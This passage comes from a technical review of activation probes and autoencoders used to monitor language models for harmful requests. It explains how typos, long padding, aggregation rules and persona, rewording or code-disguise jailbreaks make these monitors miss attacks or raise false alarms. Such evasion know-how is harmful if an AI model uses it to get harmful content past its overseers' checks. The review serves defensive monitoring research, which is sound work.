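More recent work concerns how concepts carry over from one token to the next. A standard autoencoder treats each activation separately, although the model computes it from everything that came before. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep a running strength for each concept:

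new running strength = *r* × old running strength + (1 − *r*) × strength at the current token

Each concept has its own *r*, learned during training. If *r* is close to 0, the concept disappears at the next token, and if it is close to 1, the concept lingers for many tokens. In two small language models, about 22 concepts were newly active at each token, while 400 to 500 had a running strength above zero. So *k* could be about 22 or 400 to 500, depending on whether lingering concepts count.

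The lower figure is probably the better guide to interference. Luo and colleagues restricted the autoencoder to 20 running strengths per token, and it still rebuilt the activations about as well as standard autoencoders did, so most of the lingering concepts must contribute very little. With sequences of 256 tokens, the total levelled off at 400 to 500 as training continued, but this doesn't show whether it would keep rising over a much longer input.

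The same paper has the most relevant evidence on texts that jump between subjects. Luo and colleagues joined sentences from unrelated documents and measured how long a concept's signal persisted in the activations after the concept appeared. The signal faded faster than in continuous documents. Traces of one subject therefore fade as a jumbled text moves on to others, rather than all accumulating in every activation. The experiment measured individual concepts, not their total number, so *k* could still be somewhat higher in jumbled text.

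To study long conversations, Der and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, averaged the activations over each turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from word to word and leaves broader properties such as topic and style. This makes long conversations easier to study, but it can't show whether they are more crowded, because the team set a budget of 128 concepts per turn.

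### Whether the extra concepts are real

Even the number of active concepts per token depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder. He et al. compared two training methods on the same layers of the same model. One produced about 150 active concepts per token and the other about 50, and the autoencoders with fewer active concepts reconstructed the activations at least as well.

Setting an autoencoder to use the wrong number of concepts at a time also changes which concepts it learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this using artificial activations made from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 active at once. They trained autoencoders to use 5, 11 or 18 concepts at a time, and only the one set to 11 recovered the true concepts. With a limit of 5, every dictionary entry blended several concepts that tended to occur together or to exclude each other.

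Yet these blends reconstructed the activations with an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true concepts under the same limit. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the count is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have a setting that is too low, which suggests that the real *k* is higher than the published figures.

A comparison between two kinds of input could still be valid despite this problem if the autoencoder undercounted both by the same proportion. Suresh and colleagues also retrained their autoencoder from three other random starting points and found nearly identical patterns in the energy score. But all of these autoencoders were trained on the same clean stories, so they could all miss the same concepts.

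An autoencoder learns to describe familiar activations with few concepts. If its dictionary has no entry for something unfamiliar, the autoencoder may need many poorly fitting concepts to approximate it, as someone who doesn't know the word "teal" needs several words to describe the colour. The extra concepts would then come from gaps in the dictionary, and the model itself might be representing no more concepts than usual.

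Autoencoders do worse on unfamiliar kinds of activations. When Der and colleagues applied a standard autoencoder to activations averaged over a turn, its relative error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 on the single-token activations it was trained for. An autoencoder trained on averaged activations had an error of 0.097 on them. The conversations were ordinary, and only the averaging was new to the standard autoencoder.

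In the typo experiment on GPT-2, both the language model and the autoencoder had been trained only on clean stories, so either could be responsible for the extra concepts. Suresh and colleagues did not try training a second autoencoder on the same language model's activations for misspelled text, which could show where the extra concepts came from. If the number of active concepts fell back to normal, they came from the first autoencoder.

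### Whether monitors do worse when counts rise

None of these studies plots a monitor's score against the number of active concepts. Suresh and colleagues counted concepts, but the only monitor they tested was a text classifier. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from a test of activation monitors on text with typos, the kind of input that raised the concept counts reported above.

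David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. The probe reads Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of the user's message. All three work at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. According to a Zenity Labs post about the same test, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the company deploys this kind of probe. Zenity therefore has a commercial interest in the results, especially in how well its proposed remedy works.

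The team added typos, mostly near the end of each message, that changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The typos rarely changed what the messages meant. A language model judged that the user's intent survived in 94.6% of the pairs it compared, which also included more heavily misspelled messages.

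Several details point to an explanation other than crowding for these misses, although crowding would also predict them. A typo rotated the activation at the token containing it by 43 to 56 degrees but barely changed the activation's length. Extra concepts in random directions would have lengthened the activation, so the typo seems mostly to have replaced some concepts with others.

The rotation also faded quickly, to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues used this to repair the probe. They added a fixed 30-token text after the user's message, trained the probe to read the activation at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model answered. With this change, typos lowered the catch rate only from 99.3% to 98.7%. The typos were still in the input, along with any extra concepts they had activated, so the total number of concepts in the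 input can't have been what misled the original probe.

Adding more typos did not always do more damage either. In a second test, the team misspelled every second word. Zenity Labs gives the change in catch rate for five types of probe, in percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| What the probe reads | A few slips, mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
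| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, each through a small neural network, then averaged | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, using the highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The probe that reads only the last token lost less performance when every second word had a typo than when there were three or four typos near the end. If its errors depended on the number of distinct concepts in the message, the heavily misspelled messages should have been harder. The distance between the last token and the nearest typo seems to matter more. Typos in every second word were much worse for probes that average over the whole message, because few undisturbed tokens remained to outweigh the disturbed ones.

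Unfamiliar inputs can make a probe less accurate whether or not they activate more concepts. When David and colleagues tested their probes on datasets left out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without added typos. Training the last-token probe on misspelled messages raised its catch rate on them from 85.4% to 93.8%. Much of the original loss therefore came from the lack of such messages in its training data.

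*k* may still rise at the token next to a typo, and this may cause some of the misses. A direct test would compare the number of active concepts at the token the probe reads between the messages it missed and those it caught. He et al. have published autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the base model. They found that these autoencoders carry over to the chat version at every layer except the last, which is the layer this probe reads. The test would therefore need a new autoencoder for that layer or a probe at an earlier one.

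Another experiment varied the amount of distracting material, but its probe detected wrong answers, not harm. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list that paired eight nouns with eight actions, then some filler, and then asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. A probe read the correct action from the model's activation. The researchers treated a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning that the answer was wrong.

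The team compared how well this warning and the model's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They then froze the probe and tested it with a filler load not used in training. The probe still outperformed the model's confidence on all six models, but by a smaller margin on five of them. Its average AUROC advantage fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

Ravulapalli and colleagues call the filler an "interference load", meaning distracting text rather than overlap between concept directions. They describe the new load as unseen, not heavier. Filler earlier in the prompt may leave *k* unchanged at the final token, where the probe reads activations. The result compares the probe with the model's confidence, so the probe could have become less accurate and still kept its lead if the model's confidence also became less reliable.

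## Why longer inputs cause false alarms in some monitors and misses in others

In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 10% more concepts were active per token late in a long document than in short texts. Length can still mislead a monitor because of how it combines token scores into one score for the whole input. Depending on the method, a longer input can make a harmful passage count for less or give a harmless text more chances to set off the alarm, even when no token activates many concepts at once.

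### Five aggregation rules

Let *s*ₜ be the probe's score at token *t*, before the sigmoid, and *n* the number of tokens. Developers commonly combine the scores in one of these ways:

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n* |
| Maximum | the highest *s*ₜ |
| Exponential moving average | the highest *m*ₜ, where *m*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁ and *m*₀ = 0 |
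| Attention weighting | Σ *u*ₜ*s*ₜ, where *u*ₜ = exp(*a*ₜ)/Σ exp(*a*ⱼ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average of *s* over any *L* tokens in a row |

The mean weights every token equally, while the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token. In a moving average, α sets how quickly old tokens lose their influence. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight when α = 0.5, compared with the latest 26 when α = 0.1.

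Attention weighting takes a mean in which some tokens count more than others. The probe calculates a second number, *a*ₜ, from each activation, and training adjusts this calculation so that informative tokens get large weights. Some designs also use attention weights inside each rolling window.

A probe can avoid the problem by reading only the last token, as Zenity's does, but then the model has to carry the relevant information forward to that token.

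The choice of rule matters even when texts are short. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares rules on texts of at most 512 tokens from 20 domains. Probes that read the last token averaged an AUROC of 0.952, versus 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. A performance gap between two rules is therefore evidence of a length effect only if it changes as inputs get longer.

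### A short harmful passage and a stray token

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens. The probe works well and gives each of those tokens a score of +5 and every other token −1. The alarm threshold is 0. The mean is

(100 × 5 − 99,900 × 1)/100,000 = −0.994

so the monitor misses the passage. In an input of 500 tokens, the same passage would have brought the mean to +0.2 and set off the alarm. The mean stops working at 600 tokens, where the harmful share falls to one sixth.

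A harmless input of the same length could have one token that scores +5 by accident, while every other token scores −1. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the two inputs. The attention weighting results assume that *a*ₜ is 3 higher at tokens that score +5, which gives each of them about 20 times the weight of any other token.

| Rule | 100 harmful tokens in a row | One stray token |
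|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 (miss) | −1.00 |
| Attention weighting | −0.88 (miss) | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 (false alarm) |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.00 (false alarm) |
| Maximum of rolling means, *L* = 10 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

The attention-weighted score is nearly as low as the plain mean, although it would have been +3.1 in an input of 1,000 tokens. It is low because each token in the passage gets only 20 times the weight of a harmless token, while there are 999 times as many harmless tokens. The probe would catch the passage only if the gap in *a*ₜ were at least 0.6 in an input of 1,000 tokens, 5.3 in one of 100,000 and 7.6 in one of a million. Training a probe only on short texts does little to produce such a large gap.

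The rolling mean classifies both inputs correctly because it requires several high scores close together. It would fail if the 100 harmful tokens were spread out, one in every thousand, since no ten-token window would average more than −0.4.

### How small error rates add up

If each harmless token has a chance *p* of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance that the maximum causes a false alarm is

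1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each token in a harmless input independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens, about 10% for 100,000 tokens and 63% for a million. Longer harmful inputs are also more likely to be caught, because they have more tokens that might cross the threshold.

A developer could compensate with a higher threshold. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for a million tokens requires a *p* of about one in a hundred million. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, the threshold only has to rise from 4.8 to 5.6 standard deviations above their average. It would have to rise further if extreme scores are more common than in a bell curve. Either way, the developer has to know in advance that inputs will be long. Alfano and colleagues account for length by setting thresholds according to the share of whole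 harmless agent sessions flagged, not the share of tokens.

Token scores are not independent, because neighbouring activations share most of their context. Suppose scores rise and fall together in blocks of 50 tokens. An input of 100,000 tokens then has only 2,000 independent chances to cause a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate drops from about 10% to 0.2%. The same number of tokens cross the threshold on average, but they are concentrated in fewer inputs. The rate can't exceed *n* × *p* whatever the correlation, so the formula is close to the worst case as long as *n* × *p* is small.

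*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations as the model writes an answer. The detector estimates a risk *q*ₜ at each token and combines these into a total risk of 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₜ), which can never fall as the answer gets longer. If *q* stayed at 0.001, even a harmless answer would pass a threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens. Training lowers *q* on harmless answers, but only as far as the answer lengths in the training data require, so longer harmless answers could still cause false alarms.

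The team sorted harmless answers from three language models into five equal groups by length. On S-Eval, a safety benchmark, most of the false alarms were in the longest group. The pattern was less regular on a second benchmark, WildGuard. Kelp, an earlier detector used for comparison, also made most of its S-Eval false alarms on the longest answers, so the compounding formula can't be the only cause. Longer answers may also differ in content.

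Another way to keep stray tokens from triggering an alarm is to require several flagged tokens in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, longer runs allowed a lower threshold, so the probe flagged more tokens. But the alarm came no earlier, because it could trigger only after the full run.

### Google DeepMind's test on very long inputs

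Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on probes for detecting harmful cybersecurity requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each design on 3,175 examples from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. They also used the validation data to set its threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Neither dataset contained long inputs.

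The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make the harmless ones, the team added whole code repositories on related subjects before or after ordinary coding requests. To make the attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

| Aggregation rule | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
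|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention weighting | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average (linear probe) | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

On short inputs, the five designs perform about equally well. On long ones, the mean and attention weighting miss nearly every attack, while the 20-head maximum flags most harmless inputs. The two linear probes make the cleanest comparison because both were trained with the mean. Each flags about 1% of short harmless inputs, but the moving average flags 27 times as many long ones.

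In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention weighting produced no false alarms on long inputs and missed 87.9% of attacks, as dilution predicts. They write the reverse, that attention weighting flags too many long inputs. When they trained a probe with attention weighting but used the maximum at test time, misses on long attacks fell to zero and false alarms on long harmless inputs rose to 44.0%, so changing the aggregation rule was enough to replace misses with false alarms.

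The maximum rule, MultiMax, uses several heads, each with its own weights. It adds together each head's highest score anywhere in the input, and each of these maximums grows with length. If a head's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its highest score would typically rise from 3.2 in 1,000 tokens to 4.8 in a million. The total would rise by about 16 with ten heads and 32 with twenty. This fits the finding that the ten-head version flagged only 7.8% of long harmless inputs. But these probes varied a great deal with their random starting point, so some of the gap between 7.8% and 82.1% may be chance.

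The design that the team selected for further tests takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Its false-alarm rate rose only from 0.7% on short inputs to 1.2% on long ones. If token errors were independent and the short inputs averaged, say, 1,000 tokens, the rate would have risen from 0.7% to more than 99% at 900,000 tokens. A formula that assumes independence can therefore be badly wrong for real monitors. The errors must cluster in a small number of inputs, or the added code must rarely resemble an attack.

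Some of the differences rest on only a few attacks. The miss rates on long attacks in the table all match whole numbers out of 231, so 1.7% would be four missed attacks and 3.0% would be seven. The difference between 3.0% and 99.1% is far too large for a few attacks to matter.

The results also depend on how much weight the developer gives each kind of error. An earlier version of the team's analysis gave misses only a fifth as much weight, so the chosen thresholds let more inputs through. With those thresholds, the 20-head maximum flagged 23.4% of long harmless inputs and missed 0.9% of long attacks. The moving average flagged 4.2% and missed 4.8%, the selected probe flagged 0.4% and missed 10.0%, and the mean missed every long attack.

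### Whether length or the added code was responsible

All the added text in this test was code, so length and content changed together. Code might contain more tokens that a cybersecurity probe scores as suspicious than the same amount of fiction would. If so, the false-alarm rates reflect the effect of code as well as length. The added repositories were also related to each request, which may have made them harder to distinguish from the request. An experimenter could separate the effects of length and content by adding several kinds of text at each of several lengths.

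Alfano and colleagues found that their monitors detected harm less well when more text came before it, but they caution that the inputs also differed in content.

Some of the attacks isolate the cause of misses on long inputs. These models compute each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones, so code that comes after a request can't alter the request's activations. When the harmful request is at the start of the prompt, its tokens therefore have the same scores and the same number of active concepts as they would in a short prompt. Kramár and colleagues don't break down their results by position, but the monitor that averages token scores missed 99.1% of long attacks overall, so it must have missed nearly all of those that start with the request. It missed only 13.7% of short attacks. Since the request's activations are the same in both cases, averaging must cause most of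 the misses on long prompts that start with the request.

When the request comes after the code, the activations may change. But a readable harm signal must have remained in most cases, because the selected probe caught 97.0% of long attacks while flagging only 1.2% of long harmless inputs. The 20-head maximum missed no long attacks, but this doesn't show that the signal survived, because it also flagged 82.1% of long harmless inputs and so would catch most attacks by accident.

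### Harder inputs

A rule that handles long inputs well may do badly on other kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues also tested hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that closely resemble harmful ones. The short ones included requests to explain past security breaches or review code for weaknesses. The longer ones were multi-turn conversations that discussed cybersecurity without becoming malicious. Their attacks included conversations that turned malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks applied to harmful requests, and red-team prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked the harmful request into a story. An automated judge checked that Gemini's answers to the red-team prompts were still harmful.

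The table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor for comparison.

| Monitor | False alarms, short hard negatives | False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | Misses, multi-turn attacks | Misses, jailbreaks | Misses, red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 11.4% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention weighting | 10.1% | 3.3% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Moving average (linear probe) | 16.8% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
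| Maximum, 20 heads | 6.0% | 9.8% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The moving average missed the fewest attacks in the multi-turn and red-team tests, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Its low miss rates therefore don't show that it recognises attacks better than the other probes do. The percentages suggest that there were only 61 of these harmless conversations, but the gap is large enough to be convincing.

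The mean missed 70.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 13.7% of plain short attacks. Many jailbreaks surround a request with other text, so dilution may be the reason. If so, dilution is a problem well below 900,000 tokens. Attention weighting handled the same jailbreaks much better, even though it failed on the very long inputs.

The selected probe did well on long inputs but missed 42.5% of the red-team prompts. Averaging over ten tokens helps it find a harmful passage in a long text only if the passage looks plainly harmful.

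### Training on long inputs, or asking a second monitor

A probe that uses attention weighting can work well on long inputs if it is trained on them. Kramár and colleagues trained one that flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs and missed 1.3% of long attacks. Its overall weighted error was 2.4%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.6%. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training processors' memory and the team had to keep moving data in and out.

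The rolling probe achieved similar results with short training data alone. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, also searched about 2,500 designs. The best design takes both the highest and the lowest value across the input for each of several learned quantities. It flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs and missed 4.8% of long attacks. This probe was trained only on short data, but the search received feedback on some long inputs, so its success is weaker evidence than the rolling probe's that short data are enough.

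Text monitors can also have trouble with long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks but only 11.4% of the short ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on long attacks than on short ones, with miss rates of 6.1% and 8.6%.

In the team's cascade, Flash checks only the inputs that the selected probe scores between two thresholds. To set the thresholds, the team ranked validation inputs by probe score. Their method starts by sending every input to Flash, then moves inputs from both ends of the ranking to the probe, always taking the step that adds the least error per call saved. The best cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Flash (an appendix gives 3%). It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

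Kramár and colleagues report this result for all the test sets combined, so it doesn't show how much the cascade helps with long inputs. The cascade should help with borderline scores, but a diluted attack doesn't get a borderline score. In the worked example, the mean was −0.994 with the harmful passage and −1 without it. A cascade that sent inputs scoring −0.994 to the second model would have to send almost everything. A maximum with many false alarms is also a poor first stage, because the second model would have to read most of the very long inputs, which take the most compute.

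### A moving average with a short memory

The moving average in the Gemini study comes from Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed it because averaging over a long input can hide a short dangerous passage. They trained a linear probe on the average activation of each prompt, then applied it to every token at test time and took the highest moving average of its scores, with α = 0.5. Because the activations of single tokens vary much more than averages, training needed a stronger penalty on large weights.

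In their version, each score passes through the sigmoid before averaging, so no token can contribute more than 1. After a run of zeros, one token with the maximum score raises the average to 0.5, two in a row raise it to 0.75, and four raise it to 0.94. The threshold therefore determines how many suspicious tokens in a row set off the alarm, and even a strict threshold such as 0.9 requires only four. A harmless input of 900,000 tokens has many chances to produce such a run.

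The probes read the activations of a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on prompts that sought information about biological weapons. The moving average performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model, and worse than one that used 9%. The mean performed worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. The team attributes the mean's poor result to dilution, but doesn't report results by length, so the comparison can't confirm it.

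Another of their probes adds a question at the end of the prompt about whether the prompt contains dangerous biological information, and reads only the last token. It performed about as well as the moving average. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at a single token, so the probe doesn't need an aggregation rule, but processing the extra text takes additional compute.

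Using the moving average as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation needed for monitoring more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy. The team did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it. The red-team prompts in their test data came from people attacking Claude 3.5 models protected by other classifiers.

### Requiring more evidence before an alarm

A monitor that takes more tokens into account should be less affected by stray ones. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that score an exchange as it unfolds, and found that a few high-scoring technical terms often caused false alarms. They changed the training of the probe from Constitutional Classifiers++, which averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens.

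The original training method gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows. The new one takes the eight highest windows and averages them:

training score = (sum of the eight highest window averages)/8

A harmful example now needs eight high-scoring windows to get a high score, and a harmless one gets a low score only if its eight highest-scoring windows have low scores. Because neighbouring windows overlap, all eight can lie within 23 tokens. About a sentence of suspicious text can therefore be enough for a high score, even without evidence elsewhere in the input.

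The team also penalised uneven window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows, to discourage isolated spikes. The penalty applies only to harmless training examples. Harmful exchanges can include small talk between dangerous requests, and penalising their uneven scores made the probe less accurate.

At test time, the probe uses a moving average of the window scores, as the Anthropic post does for single tokens, but with α = 0.1. The team tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.7, and performance fell with each increase. This suggests that the Gemini study's α of 0.5 contributed to the moving average's false alarms, although no one has tested 0.1 on inputs of 900,000 tokens.

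On biology test sets with Llama 3.1 8B, the new training method raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.982. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it improved the detection rate by 35.6%. The original probe scored 65.4 out of 100 on a version of the AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the low end. Averaging the top eight windows raised this to 78.8, and the penalty raised it to 82.2. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging the windows, which requires more evidence.

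The rolling-mean design from the Gemini study scored only 56.5 in this comparison. On one set of biology conversations, it scored 19.6, against 68.3 for the new method. The conversations in these domains averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the low scores came from harmless technical terms, which can easily fill a ten-token window, rather than from extreme length.

He, Sel and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, based on 64 terms associated with biological weapons. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts. The new method still had a higher AUROC than the original probe, by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B.

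Requiring more evidence doesn't prevent false alarms when harmless text repeatedly scores high. The new probe still wrongly flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. It also does worse on long professional conversations full of specialist terms, according to He, Sel and colleagues, where many consecutive windows score high and there is no isolated spike for averaging to smooth out.

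## How surrounding text weakens the harm signal inside the model

Averaging token scores can hide a harmful passage even when the probe scores every token correctly. Surrounding text can also weaken the harm signal before any monitor reads it, by changing the activations themselves. Unlike interference, this makes the harm concept itself less strongly present, and it can happen even when the surrounding text activates few concepts.

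Text that follows a harmful request can weaken the harm signal in the activations of later tokens, including the final token of the prompt, which many probes read. It can't change the activations of the request itself.

### Attention as a weighted average

Information moves between tokens through attention heads. Each layer has dozens of them, and each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head gives token *j* a relevance score *e*ⱼ. It turns these scores into weights with softmax, the same formula as in an attention-weighted probe, and outputs a weighted average:

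weight of *j* = exp(*e*ⱼ)/Σ exp(*e*ᵢ)

output = Σ (weight of *j*) × *v*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*'s activation. The weights add up to 1, so any weight that goes to one token is lost to the others.

Suppose a prompt contains ten harmful tokens with a relevance score of 5, and every other token scores 0. Each harmful token then gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. Suppose also that *v*ⱼ extends by 1 along the harm direction for harmful tokens and by 0 for the rest. The harm signal that this head passes to the final token is then equal to the total weight on the harmful tokens:

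| Tokens in the prompt | Harm signal at the final token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 |

The harmful text is the same in every row. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 on this signal would miss it in any prompt longer than about 1,500 tokens.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this dilution is unavoidable in long enough inputs. If the highest and lowest relevance scores differ by at most δ, no token among *n* can have a weight above exp(δ)/*n*. The proof covers every softmax head in a standard transformer. They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the largest item at those sizes, but spread to the other items as the sets grew.

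A larger δ delays dilution. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average δ was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, two small open models from Google, so the example above is close to an average head. But one head in Gemma 2B reached 14.8. If the ten harmful tokens had the top score and all the others had the bottom score, that head would still give the harmful tokens 99.6% of its weight among 100,000 tokens. A few heads with a large δ could therefore preserve the harm signal even when most heads lose it.

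The limit comes from softmax, not from attention in general. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't have to reduce the weight on other tokens.

### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Dilution reduces the weight on harmful tokens whatever the harmless text is about. Jailbreaks, by contrast, use particular wording, and their effect depends on which of two internal signals a monitor reads. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both. A harm direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, and a refusal direction tracks whether it is about to decline. They computed each as a difference between two averages:

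direction = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

rescaled to length 1. Both directions use the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts but different tokens. The harm direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from the formatting token that follows it. Earlier work had shown that removing the refusal direction from the activations stops a model from refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

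In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separate in layers 20 to 28. There, a prompt can activate one without the other. Chua and colleagues compared three families of successful jailbreaks at layer 27:

| Prompt | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Both readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Request framed by a persona | High | Low | High |
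| Reworded request | Below that of harmless prompts | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | Near that of harmless prompts | Near that of harmless prompts | Weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

A monitor built on the refusal direction would tend to miss the persona prompts. The reworded prompts would tend to get past a monitor built on the harm direction, and they succeeded despite a high refusal reading, so a high reading doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, had also found that jailbreak prompts reduce the final token's similarity to the refusal direction, though they didn't measure harm separately. Harmless text that the model writes itself can have a similar effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) links long harmless reasoning to weaker refusal signals inside the model.

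The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are less clear. Code disguise again looked harmless, but the paper describes the reworded requests once as moderate to high in both directions and once as negative for harm.

The low harm readings may also partly reflect differences in style. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, a list of bluntly worded requests, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The difference between their averages reflects every way the two sets differ, including style. A polite rewording could score low partly because it doesn't sound like AdvBench, even if the model represents the harm in some other direction. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised prompts in the data used to compute the directions.

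### The signal returns during the answer

The team computed new directions for the model's answers, using the first 32 tokens of each. Once the model had begun to comply, the persona and reworded requests were almost indistinguishable from plain harmful ones along both directions, because the model's own undisguised harmful words were now part of its input. The harm signal recovers less with code disguise, perhaps because the answer itself is partly disguised.

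A monitor that reads the answer may therefore catch a request it missed in the prompt. The comparison somewhat favors such a monitor, because Chua and colleagues read each family at the token where its signal peaked. A real monitor would have to search for that token, and taking the highest score would also pick up stray peaks in harmless answers. They report average readings, not miss rates or false-alarm rates.

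They used the finding to retrain the models, so that harm and refusal would activate together. For a harmful prompt, their method, HARC, adds this penalty during training:

max(0, *m* − harm reading) + max(0, *m* − refusal reading)

where *m* is a target that both readings should reach. Similar terms apply to the answer, and harmless prompts are penalised for positive readings. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. For code disguise on Llama, it fell only from 35% to 29%. The penalty can strengthen a signal that is already present, but code-disguised prompts barely activate either direction, so it has little to amplify.

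### Attention heads that keep responding to harm

Even when a jailbreak succeeds, much of the model may still respond to the harm. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreak versions of those harmful requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the jailbreak version. Out of about 10,000 attempts, this left 176 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

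The team examined 416 heads in the first 13 layers of Llama 3 8B. Of these, 80 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and responded about equally with and without the jailbreak. Another 21, mostly in the earliest layers, responded more weakly with the jailbreak, and 17, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern.

A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so Yin and colleagues could calculate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the change. The original request had similar effects on both groups of heads. The added jailbreak text pushed the weakened heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened heads up by about the same amount. Dilution can't explain this, since harmless filler that only took weight away would move both groups towards their normal level, so the content of the surrounding text matters here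 as well as its quantity.

The weakened heads are few, but refusal depends on them. When the team suppressed eight of them, Llama 3 answered 95% of the plain harmful requests, up from almost none. When they suppressed 21 random heads instead, it answered only 4%. A jailbreak can therefore prevent a refusal by affecting a small part of the model while other parts still register the harm.

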